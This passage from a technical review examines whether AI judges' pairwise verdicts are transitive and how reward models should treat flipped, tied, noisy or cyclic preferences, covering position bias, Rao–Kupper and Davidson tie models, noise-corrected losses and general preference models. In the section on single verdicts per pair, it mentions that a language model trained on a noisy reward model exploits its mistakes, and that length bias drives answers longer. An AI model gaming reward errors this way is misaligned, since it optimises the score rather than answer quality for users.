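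They read the choice probabilities from the models' first token, so their results contain no sampling error and they could check each condition directly, without Bayes factors. The conditions were weak stochastic transitivity, a mixture of orderings, and a decisive ordering, in which the model follows one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair.

| Model | Sets with a weak ordering | Sets with a decisive ordering | Sets that fit a mixture |
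|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash together | 17 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Of DeepSeek's 60 sets, 36 had at least a weak ordering, whereas fewer than one in 400 would have had one if the probabilities had been random. Only eight had a decisive ordering, so DeepSeek's verdicts usually followed a ranking, but only loosely.

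At least 23 of the 36 sets with a weak ordering didn't fit any mixture of rankings, so their verdicts must resemble the hard comparison in the table above more than those of a judge that alternates between rankings. At least 11 of the 60 sets fitted neither a weak ordering nor a mixture.

Si got a different result when comparing similar explanations for two sets of human choices, one about snacks and one about which images looked alike. Differences between people explained the failures of strong stochastic transitivity better than hard comparisons did. But Si's data combined many people's choices, whereas each of Wasson and colleagues' sets came from one model answering questions in one order.

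Even where a model had an ordering, changing the presentation usually changed it. Reversing the order of the scenes changed the ranking, or the triples that violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group of scenes, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst violation to ranking it second from last. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, and its results stayed the same in three of its six groups. The 26 cases include small changes, such as two neighbouring principles trading places, as well as large ones like Grok's.

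Position bias can create an ordering as well as disturb one. If every question listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that always picked the first scene would rank them in exactly that sequence. Reversing the sequence would reverse its ranking. A weak ordering found with only one order of presentation therefore does not show that a model has ranked the options by their content.

### When averaging creates an ordering

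Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets and ran the tests again. Four of the five models now had a weak ordering and fitted a mixture. All four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people do. Gemini's average fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's own sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact.

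Averaging favours mixtures because an average of several mixtures of orderings is also a mixture. Averaging therefore never spoils the fit, but it can turn sets of rates that don't fit into an average that does. By contrast, averaging can create or destroy a weak ordering. In Wasson and colleagues' example, the rates for A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a single ranking, but their averages, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, form a cycle.

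The agreement among the four models may also be partly due to the scenes. Human raters had judged the scenes of physical harm more serious than the scenes of disloyalty in all six groups. A model that responded only to how serious a scene was would tend to rank the two principles the same way.

However, averaging over the two presentation orders differs from averaging over different scenes, and it can recover a real ordering. Suppose a judge's scores for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and it adds 1 point to whichever answer comes first. One set of questions shows A before B, B before C and C before A, and a second set reverses every pair. The table gives the rates at which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A mixture of orderings can explain these rates only if they add up to between 1 and 2.

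| Questions | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 2.18 |
| Reversed set | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 1.50 |

Each set contains a cycle that no mixture can explain, and the two cycles run in opposite directions. But averaging the two sets gives the judge's true ranking, with A ahead of both B and C, and B ahead of C.

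Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and scenes at the same time, so their results don't show how much of the new structure came from each kind of averaging. Averaging the two orders within each group of scenes would show this, and they have published the probabilities needed.

Even when averaging recovers the right ranking, it hides how easily the order of the answers sways the judge. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated research ideas, reports order-sensitive pairs separately and ranks models only on pairs where the same answer wins in both orders. It also counts the two orders as one observation, because treating them as independent would double the apparent sample size. But unstable pairs are more likely to be close, so leaving them out can exaggerate the gaps between models.

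### Why mixtures can predict better and still fail

Wasson and colleagues found little support for mixtures of orderings, but Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predicted unseen choices better than a single Bradley–Terry ordering did. These findings are compatible because a mixture can predict choices better than the Bradley–Terry model and still be wrong. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture reproduced the choice probabilities; they did not compare its predictions with another model's.

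Exact probabilities also make their test very strict. Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.999, B over C with 0.999 and A over C with 0.95. It follows one ranking almost all the time and easily counts as decisive. But 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.95 is 1.048, which is more than 1, so no mixture fits. In 20 sampled runs, there is a 36% chance that A would beat C every time, and then nobody could detect the violation. Some of the 47 sets that failed the mixture test may have failed by margins this small.

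Chawla and colleagues also fitted their model to choices pooled over four prompts and both orders. Pooling made it easier for a mixture to fit, since averaging can only help a mixture.

The guessing rate is a less likely explanation. Chawla and colleagues include one and Wasson and colleagues don't, but a general mixture of orderings can produce the same results as guessing, because a judge that draws every possible ranking equally often splits evenly on every pair. The Bradley–Terry model is itself a mixture of orderings, so Chawla and colleagues' model couldn't have reproduced the 47 failed sets exactly at any guessing rates. Guessing matters more for the decisive ordering, since a model that guesses in more than 20% of runs can't reach a probability of 0.9.

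The items and the way of answering also differed. Chawla and colleagues' tasks had 50 items each, not seven, and included questions of fact. Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning in all five models because they needed the probabilities of the first token. They leave open whether deliberation would make choices more transitive. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that it would. Its judges, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, gave more accurate but less transitive verdicts when they wrote out their reasoning before comparing two answers.

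Neither study compared a mixture with the most obvious alternative, a single ordering in which some pairs are harder to compare than others. Researchers could fit both models to the same choices, keep the two orders of presentation separate, and check which model better predicts choices between pairs left out of the fitting.

Another test is to have the judge make all three comparisons within one run. If the judge draws one ordering per run and sticks to it, no run would contain a cycle, even if the majority verdicts over many runs formed one. But the judge would see its earlier verdicts and might avoid contradicting them. A lack of cycles would therefore be only weak evidence that the judge draws an ordering for each run, though frequent cycles within runs would be strong evidence against this.

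## Training a reward model when flips are read as ties or as noise

When a judge's verdicts flip, a developer can change the record of each comparison, which normally names only a winner and a loser, or change the training formula. The right change depends on why the verdicts flip. If the answers are nearly equal in quality, the reward model should score them about the same. If the judge is guessing, the true difference in quality is larger than the verdicts suggest.

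### How the training loss treats a split verdict

Let d = r_A − r_B be the difference between the scores that a reward model gives to answers A and B. A verdict for A adds −log σ(d) to the training loss, and a verdict for B adds −log σ(−d). If the judge has compared the pair many times and a share p of its verdicts favour A, the average loss is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, which means

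d = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The best score difference is therefore the log-odds of the choice probability, which is the Bradley–Terry quality gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. With enough verdicts per pair, flips do no harm, and the reward model learns from their frequency how far apart two answers are in quality.

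But most datasets hold only one verdict per pair. Then p is either 1 or 0, and the loss has no lowest point, because widening the score gap in the winner's favor always reduces it. Suppose A and B are equally good and the judge happens to pick A. At d = 0 the slope of the loss is −0.5, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. On another run the judge might have picked B, and training would have moved the scores the other way.

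The damage depends on what the reward model can learn from other pairs. If the data contain thousands of equal pairs, and nothing distinguishes the winners from the losers, the training updates cancel out and the model does best by scoring both sides alike. A flexible model can instead memorise individual verdicts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models trained on noisy preferences tend to do this, and that a language model trained on their scores then exploits the mistakes. Developers have usually trained reward models for only one pass over the data to avoid such overfitting, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a second pass sometimes improved their reward models.

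The pushes also fail to cancel if an irrelevant feature, such as length, influences the verdicts. If the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs of equally good answers, the reward model can lower its loss by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher. It may then apply the same bonus to pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

### Labels that allow a tie

If flips mean near-equality, the simplest remedy is to keep the pair and replace the recorded winner with a soft label, a number z between 0 and 1 that takes the place of p in the loss. A win for A counts as 1, a win for B as 0 and a tie as 0.5. A tie pulls the two scores together, more strongly the further apart they are. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) credits Nakano and colleagues with an early use of this method for ties.

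In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) show that soft labels are safe on only one condition, that the labels for a pair (A, B) average to the probability that A is chosen. If that probability is 0.8, for example, a rater who declares a tie 40% of the time and a win for A 60% of the time meets the condition, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. The best score difference is the same as with forced choices, but the labels have a variance of 0.06 instead of 0.16, so the reward model can learn more from the same number of pairs. In their experiments, replacing some clear preferences with ties improved the reward model with the total number of examples held fixed.

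An AI judge can supply finer labels than win, loss or tie. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three sources: the average of repeated verdicts, a preference score stated in words, and the probabilities of the tokens that express each verdict. These sources can disagree. Landesberg asked GPT-5 for the probability that one answer was better and found an average calibration error of 0.12, against 0.27 for its token probabilities. Calibration is how well a probability matches the chance of being right, not how often the judge would repeat its verdict. A reward model trained on calibrated probabilities learns how likely an answer is to be better, while one trained on the share of repeated verdicts learns how consistently this judge prefers it.

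Two older models give ties a probability of their own. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 adds a threshold a to the Bradley–Terry model, so a judge declares a winner only if the difference it perceives is large enough:

P(A wins) = σ(d − a)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − a)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

This is a noisy version of Luce's threshold. The Davidson model of 1970 instead keeps the odds between a win for A and a win for B at e^d, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and makes ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

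P(A wins) = 1 / D

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) / D

P(B wins) = e^(−d) / D, where D = 1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2).

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that equally good answers tie half the time, which gives a = ln 3 and ν = 1. The table uses these values.

| Score difference | Rao–Kupper: A wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson: A wins | Davidson: tie |
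|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

In training, a win pushes the two answers' scores apart and a tie pushes them together. Under the Rao–Kupper model, a tie pushes the scores together harder when they are far apart, because the model assigns a much lower probability to ties between answers with widely different scores.

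The Davidson model suits a common way of recording ties. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model but adds b points to whichever answer comes first. The judge sees each pair once in each order, and the developer records a tie when the verdicts disagree. If A's quality exceeds B's by q and the two verdicts are independent, A wins both times with probability σ(q + b) σ(q − b), and B wins both times with probability σ(−q − b) σ(−q + b). The ratio of these probabilities is e^(2q), which doesn't depend on the position bonus b. The recorded wins and ties then follow the Davidson formula exactly, with d = 2q and ν = (e^b + e^(−b)) / 2.

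A developer who fits ν to the data can therefore recover the quality gaps, at twice their size, even from a judge with a strong position bias. ν is 1 without bias and 3.8 with a 2-point bonus. Soft labels do worse on the same records. With q = 1 and b = 2, the labels 1, 0.5 and 0 average 0.61, so the reward model learns a difference of 0.45 instead of 1. The Davidson result depends on the bonus being the same for every pair, which is unlikely to be exactly true of any judge.

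### What tie-aware training has achieved

Two papers from 2024 brought these models into preference training for language models. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) examined what happens when raters who would have called a tie must pick a winner and toss a coin to do it. They proved that a reward model trained on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss learns differences that are too small. With the tie rates in the table above, a true difference of 2 shrinks to 1.61. The shrinkage never exceeds ln[(1 + θ²) / 2θ], where θ = e^a, which is 0.51 points here.

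So forced choices can both create false score differences and shrink real ones. When two responses are equally good, a random choice between them pushes their scores apart. Across many pairs that the reward model treats alike, the random choices average out to 50% and shrink the score differences learned from real preferences.

Some of their tests used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the stored pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become than under the starting model, multiplied by a constant β. Correcting the predicted shrinkage raised a very small model's accuracy on unseen preferences from 53.3% to as much as 60.4%. Two AI judges also compared a larger model trained with the correction to the same model trained without it, and the corrected version won 54–56% of the comparisons.

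Liu, Ge and Zhu also had these two judges label which pairs in a dataset of more than 160,000 were equally good. Llama 3 70B labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 72B labeled 3,553. Tie-aware training helped more as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose, but it did slightly worse with Qwen's labels, perhaps because Qwen labeled too many pairs as ties. The fourfold difference between the two counts is a problem for anyone who relies on a single judge to label ties.

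Chen and colleagues tested tie-aware versions of DPO on translation and summarisation. For translation, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The table shows the score differences that four training methods produced on Chinese–English pairs the models hadn't seen, with β = 0.1.

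| Training data and method | Clear pairs, average difference | Tied pairs, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only, ordinary DPO | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs, all with a winner | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Clear and tied pairs, Rao–Kupper | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Clear and tied pairs, Davidson | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The model trained without tied pairs gave large, arbitrary score differences to nearly equal translations, often larger than its average difference on clear pairs. Adding tied pairs with a forced winner reduced the spread but also shrank the differences on clear pairs. Only the tie-aware methods made the typical difference on tied pairs smaller than the average difference on clear ones.

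The gains in translation and summary quality were more modest. Adding tied pairs with forced winners made ordinary DPO worse. Labelling them as ties avoided that decline and roughly matched training on clear pairs alone, while keeping the model closer to its starting point. The tied translations were close on the chosen quality measure, so these results support tie labels for near-equal answers but not for every flip.

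Later work has extended the idea to judges that report how much better one answer is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide the scale of score differences into zones such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", with a tie zone in the middle, and learn the boundaries from the data. With only three zones and symmetrical boundaries, their probability model is the Rao–Kupper model. Their method replaces settings that developers had picked by hand, such as the soft labels 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 that one earlier method gave to four strengths of preference.

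Their method matched or beat these hand-set alternatives on several benchmarks, and about 85% of its predictions on unseen pairs were within one level of the recorded preference. But its tie zone covers both pairs that a rater finds about equal and pairs the rater is unsure about. The method therefore treats indecisiveness as indifference and pulls the scores together either way.

### Testing reward models on equal answers

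Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score. On a benchmark of research proposals, *IdeaReward* (2026) found that judges limited to whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40–60% of pairs, while its own reward models tied on about 1% or fewer. The lower tie rate doesn't show that the reward models detected more real differences, because scores with many decimals will differ even for equally good answers.

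Benchmarks also differ in how they count ties. *IsoVRBench* (2026) notes that most exclude them when calculating accuracy. Among the nine video reward models it compared, VisionReward ranked second on the pairs it decided, but seventh when the 21% of pairs on which it expressed no preference counted as wrong. *Omni-Reward* (2025) added "tie" as a possible answer, and its own model's accuracy fell from 73.68% to 65.36%. Part of that fall may be because the extra option lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 33%.

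*RewardBench 2* has a more direct test. Its Ties subset contains 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. The gap between its lowest-scoring correct answer and its highest-scoring incorrect one also has to be larger than the gap between its highest and lowest scores for correct answers. A model that gives red 9 points, green 5, violet 3 and the incorrect answer pink 2 meets the first requirement but fails the second, because violet leads pink by only 1 point while red leads violet by 6. The final score combines the two requirements.

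The top 21 models in the published ranking scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on this subset. The best overall model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The largest, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 88.3, so a model can do well on this test without being trained on explicit tie labels.

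The training data had a large effect on the Ties score. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 after training on one preference collection, 56.0 after training on another and 87.6 after training on both. Combining the collections raised the score for every starting model on which this was tried. One plausible explanation is that irrelevant features that happen to predict the winner in one collection predict it less well in the other. But each figure comes from the best of several training runs, which makes the comparison look more reliable than it is. The Ties subset also uses obviously equal answers, and a reward model that treats "red" and "green" alike may still have arbitrary preferences between two long essays.

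### Correcting for guesses

If the judge guesses in a share α of its runs, the remedy is to undo the effect of the guesses. Suppose it would pick A in 90% of runs when it judges properly, but guesses in 40% of all runs. The observed rate is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.74.

A reward model trained with the ordinary loss then learns a reward difference of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Subtracting 0.2 from the observed rate and dividing by 0.6 recovers the original 90%.

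The same correction can go into the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for DPO in which each recorded label is wrong with a known probability ε. A guess gives the opposite verdict half the time, so α = 0.4 corresponds to ε = 0.2. The corrected loss for a recorded winner is

[(1 − ε) × (loss if the label is right) − ε × (loss if the label is reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

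With ε = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite verdict. Its average over many verdicts is lowest at the true difference of 2.20. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. The *Guide* puts most real error rates between 0.05 and 0.2.

However, the correction makes memorisation worse. With a single verdict per pair, the ordinary loss approaches zero as the scores move apart, but the corrected loss falls below zero without limit. A safer alternative is to include the guesses in the predicted probability, which gives the loss −log[α/2 + (1 − α) σ(d)]. This loss has the same minimum when there are many verdicts, can't fall without limit, and gives little weight to a verdict that strongly contradicts the reward model's scores.

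Neither version recovers the information lost to guessing. In the example, a developer needs about six times as many verdicts to estimate the 90% rate as precisely as they could without guessing.

The correction also needs the right guessing rate, and the flip rate is a poor substitute for it. Suppose a developer takes a judge that picks A in 55% of runs and treats the other 45% as errors. The corrected rate is (0.55 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.90) = 1, so A appears certain to win. The same happens with any split other than 50–50. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for flips on close pairs, and this correction adjusts for them a second time. Developers can check the assumed rate against the judge's verdicts, because guessing limits how often the judge can pick the same response. For α = 0.4, the limit is 80% of runs. If the judge exceeds that limit on many pairs, the assumed rate is too high.

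Majority voting causes a milder version of the problem by making close answers look further apart. If a judge picks A in 60% of runs, A wins about 75% of 11-run majority votes, so a reward model trained on those votes learns a reward difference of 1.12 instead of 0.41.

When one of two labels is true, a developer may want stretching. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studied reward models that check each step of a solution. To label a step, a language model completed the solution eight times from that point. The share that succeeded could serve as a soft label or be converted into a hard label of right or wrong. The two did about equally well on unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better after the researchers filtered the data by consensus. A soft label below 1 on a correct step only adds noise, because the step isn't partly correct.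 This supports treating flips as errors when the question has a definite answer, but it offers little evidence about flips between two essays of similar quality.

### Errors that keep or change the order

Guesses shrink differences without reversing them, but they shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones. With α = 0.4, the difference learned from repeated verdicts on one pair can't exceed 1.39, and true differences of 2.2 and 5 become 1.05 and 1.36.

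A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't reproduce such compressed differences exactly. If three answers are spaced 2.2 points apart, the observed rates imply differences of 1.05 between neighbours but only 1.34 between the first and the third. If the judge compares all three pairs equally often, the reward model learns a difference of about 0.82 between neighbours and still ranks the answers correctly.

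If the judge has a length bias, taking a majority vote over more runs can make the wrong label more likely. Suppose the shorter answer is better by 1 point, but the judge adds 1.5 points to the longer one. The better answer then wins only 38% of runs, and a majority vote over 101 runs picks the worse answer about 99% of the time.

Position bias does less harm when the answers are shown in random order. A reward model scores each answer without its position as an input, so the bias acts much like guessing. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, labels whose error rate depends on whether the first or second answer is better can be treated as labels with a single error rate. But if a pipeline always shows the new model's answer first, position bias becomes a preference for the new model's style.

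A single error rate is a simplification. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. If a judge guesses on every proof but never on a short factual answer, a correction based on its average error rate is too weak for the proofs and too strong for the factual answers.

### The cost of each misreading

The table shows the score differences that four treatments would produce from many repeated verdicts on one pair.

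| Judge | Choice probability | Train on that probability | Correct for 40% guessing | Call any flip a tie | Keep only the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2.20, guesses in 40% of runs | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.20 | 0 | no limit |
| Gap of 1.05, never guesses | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.20 | 0 | no limit |
| Gap of 0, never guesses | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no limit, in either direction |

The first two judges produce identical verdicts, so any treatment of flips gives the same result for both and can be right for at most one. The second judge never guessed, so correcting its verdicts for guessing makes the estimated difference twice the real one. Treating any flip as a tie erases a real difference for both judges.

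False ties can discard a lot of useful information. Landesberg had GPT-5 choose the better of two answers, either by scoring each separately or by comparing them directly. The separate scores, which often tied, achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, while direct comparison achieved 61.2%. The sample included some deliberately bad answers, which raised both figures. A reward model trained to treat the tied pairs as equal would learn to ignore many differences that the judge could detect.

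False score differences are probably worse than real differences that are scored too small. A language model trained on a reward model's scores is usually also penalized, with weight β, for moving away from its starting point. If every score difference is half its proper size, halving β restores the intended balance between score and penalty. Changing β can't correct a reward model that wrongly favors longer answers, and further training will make the language model's answers longer because that raises their score.

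When the cause of the flips is unknown, the safest of the four labels is therefore the choice probability averaged over both orders. It understates differences if the judge guesses, but it doesn't create a preference between answers that the judge treats alike. It also keeps the information needed for a later correction, which is lost if only the winner is stored.

### Discarding unstable pairs

Many developers avoid the choice between ties and noise by dropping close pairs. Chen and colleagues report that the Llama 3 team used only pairs in which raters had called one answer "better" or "significantly better". The Qwen2 team had a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers. The theoretical argument for dropping close pairs is that clear preferences imply wide gaps between rewards. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) establishes this link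 for both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

Keeping only the pairs on which k independent runs agree multiplies every learned reward difference by k. For example, if a judge picks A in 73% of runs, two runs that agree pick A in 88% of cases, and the learned difference doubles from 1 to 2. For the same reason as in the Davidson model, the two-run filter also cancels a constant position bonus, but only if the runs use opposite orders.

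Badshah and colleagues instead filter by the judge's uncertainty, as described earlier, and set the cut-off using a sample with human labels. For an error limit of 10%, the accepted verdicts in that sample must include at least nine correct ones for every wrong one, plus ten more correct ones as a margin for sampling error. The human labels guard against biases that make a judge confidently wrong, which filtering by agreement alone can't do. But Badshah and colleagues excluded pairs that people had called ties, so the limit doesn't apply to equally good answers, for which neither verdict is right.

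Filtering out flipped pairs removes the evidence that two answers deserve similar scores. The DPO model trained only on clear pairs, for example, gave tied translations large and arbitrary score differences. If flips come from the judge's limitations, filtering also removes more of the pairs on subjects that the judge ranks poorly. A reward model might then see many short factual answers and few long proofs, and its scores for proofs would depend on what it learned from other kinds of answers.

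Some of the discarded pairs may reflect opposed preferences rather than near-ties. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of answers on a five-level scale. Their overall preferences conflicted on 45.64% of pairs, and on 37.23% their judgments formed separate clusters instead of gathering around a tie. Dropping those pairs removes the disagreement from the data, and a soft label of 0.5 makes it look the same as indifference.

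## Training a reward model when preferences are cyclic or mixed

In the mild cycle discussed earlier, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 60% of runs each, so all three answers have an average win rate of 50%. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on equal numbers of each comparison gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. It scores the answers as if the judge were indifferent, although the judge clearly leans one way on each pair.

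*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If the data are unlimited and each answer can have any score, the loss is lowest when every answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted average, so the fitted scores always rank answers by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda score. A cycle of three answers in which each beats the next 90% of the time therefore also produces three equal scores.

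A mild cycle is hard to detect from the training loss. In the 60% cycle, a reward model that gives every response the same score has an average loss of 0.693 per verdict, while a model that predicted the exact choice probabilities would have a loss of 0.673.

The three scores are equal only if the data cover the three answers evenly. If a developer never compares A with C, the reward model puts A 0.81 points above C and predicts that A will win 69% of their comparisons, when it actually wins 40%. Near-duplicates also distort the scores. If the pool contains two almost identical versions of A, C usually beats both, so its average win rate rises to 53% while B's falls to 47%. The reward model then ranks C first and B last. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many variants of one answer, so when preferences are cyclic, the ranking can depend on which variants the developer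 sampled.

### When a reward can represent preferences

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that no reward model that gives each answer a single score, whether Bradley–Terry or another kind, can represent majority preferences that contain a cycle. They require only that A have a higher reward than B whenever more than half of the verdicts favour A, however small the difference in reward. Assuming that no pair splits exactly evenly, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

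To match a cycle of preferences, the rewards would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible. If there is no cycle, at least one answer is unbeaten. Otherwise every answer would lose to another, and tracing those losses would eventually lead back to an earlier answer. We can therefore match the preferences by giving an unbeaten answer the highest reward, then giving the next highest to an answer unbeaten among the rest, and so on.

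However, Bradley–Terry training may not find the reward that the theorem shows to exist. Suppose A beats both B and C in 51% of runs, and B beats C in 90%. The majority verdicts contain no cycle and rank the answers A, B, C. But B's average win rate is 69.5% and A's is 51%, so the fitted scores put B first. Removing every cycle from a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the top reward goes to the answer that beats all the others.

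Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles are almost inevitable when there are many answers. They assume each labeller has a strict ranking, drawn at random by picking the first answer with probability proportional to its weight, then the second from those left in the same way, and so on. With three or more labellers and weights within fixed limits, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

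Cycles in majority votes are weak evidence that AI judges have cyclic preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller puts A above B with probability λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B), where λ is an answer's weight and r = ln λ is its reward, so the underlying probabilities contain no cycle. Cycles still appear in the votes because, as the number of pairs grows and the number of labellers stays fixed, some close votes favour the answer with the lower weight. If the labellers are three runs of one AI judge, these cycles are sampling error, but if they are three people whose views the developer wants to represent, the cycles are real features of that group.

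### Deleting the verdicts that form cycles

Developers who regard cycles as errors can remove them before training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *ELSPR*, filtering verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max, a large Alibaba model, before training a smaller judge on them. Developers could apply the same filter to a reward model's data.

For each question, Qwen2.5-Max compared pairs of answers from 14 chatbots in both orders. The method represents the results as a tournament graph, where each point is an answer and each arrow runs from the loser to the winner. If the winner changes with the order, arrows run both ways, as they would for a tie. An algorithm then finds every group of answers in which a path of arrows leads from each member to every other. Within each group, the method ranks the answers by how many arrows point at them and keeps only the verdicts that agree with this ranking. This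 step deleted about 20% of the verdicts.

In a simple three-answer cycle, one arrow points at each answer, so the method ranks all three as tied. The judge had to pick a winner every time, so none of its six verdicts matches a tie, and the method deletes them all. A reward model trained on the remaining data would have no direct evidence that the three answers should get similar scores.

Yu and colleagues measured non-transitivity as the share of answers that belong to such groups, excluding groups in which every pair ties. They trained each judge on verdicts from the same source as its test questions. Averaged over five test sets, the share was 59.9% after training on all the verdicts and 46.7% after training on the cleaned ones. It was 60.1% when a random 20% of the verdicts were deleted instead, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. Agreement with human raters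 rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

The measure also greatly overstates how common cycles are. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers correctly, except that position bias makes its verdict on neighbours in the ranking flip when their order is swapped. Arrows then run both ways between neighbours, forming a path from the worst answer back to the best, so all seven belong to one group. The measure counts 100% of them as non-transitive, although the judge has a single ranking and a modest position bias. The 67.96% that Yu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Max may therefore consist largely of near-ties, and they list differences too small to notice as one cause. When they allowed the judges to declare ties, the benefit of cleaning shrank to about 3 percentage points, from 78.5% to 75.1%.

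*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a gentler pipeline for reward-model data, which checks the labels against a reward model tested on human-verified examples, then corrects or down-weights any preference in a cycle that contradicts that model. A model that gives each response a single score must contradict at least one preference in every cycle, so this check would also treat a genuine cycle as an error.

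### Scores that can represent a cycle

A general preference model keeps the cycles and gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, described in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), the list is a pair of numbers, which Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, scale to lie on a circle. If the two answers are at angles θ_A and θ_B, then

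s(A,B) = sin(θ_A − θ_B) and P(A,B) = σ(λ s(A,B)),

where λ sets how strongly the preferences are expressed and can vary with the prompt. The score is antisymmetric, meaning that s(B,A) = −s(A,B), so the two choice probabilities always add up to 1. With A at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°, each answer is 120° ahead of the next and C is 120° ahead of A. All three scores are 0.87, and λ = 0.47 reproduces the 60% cycle exactly.

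When each answer is represented by more numbers, the model adds up the scores from several circles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that 2k numbers per answer are enough to reproduce any antisymmetric set of scores among k answers. The model can therefore fit cycles created by chance, so a good fit to the training data isn't evidence that the cycles are real.

One circle can't represent a cycle together with a fourth answer that beats all three. An answer beats only those less than half a turn behind it, while the members of a cycle are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add an ordinary reward:

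s(A,B) = r_A − r_B + cyclic score.

A high enough reward lets the fourth answer win without changing the cycle below it. Huang and colleagues confirmed this on artificial cycles built from ratings on several criteria. They then trained all three kinds of model on a standard preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table shows the average accuracy of each kind, with the general and hybrid models represented by the better of two sizes.

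| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid of the two | 57.63% | 70.95% |

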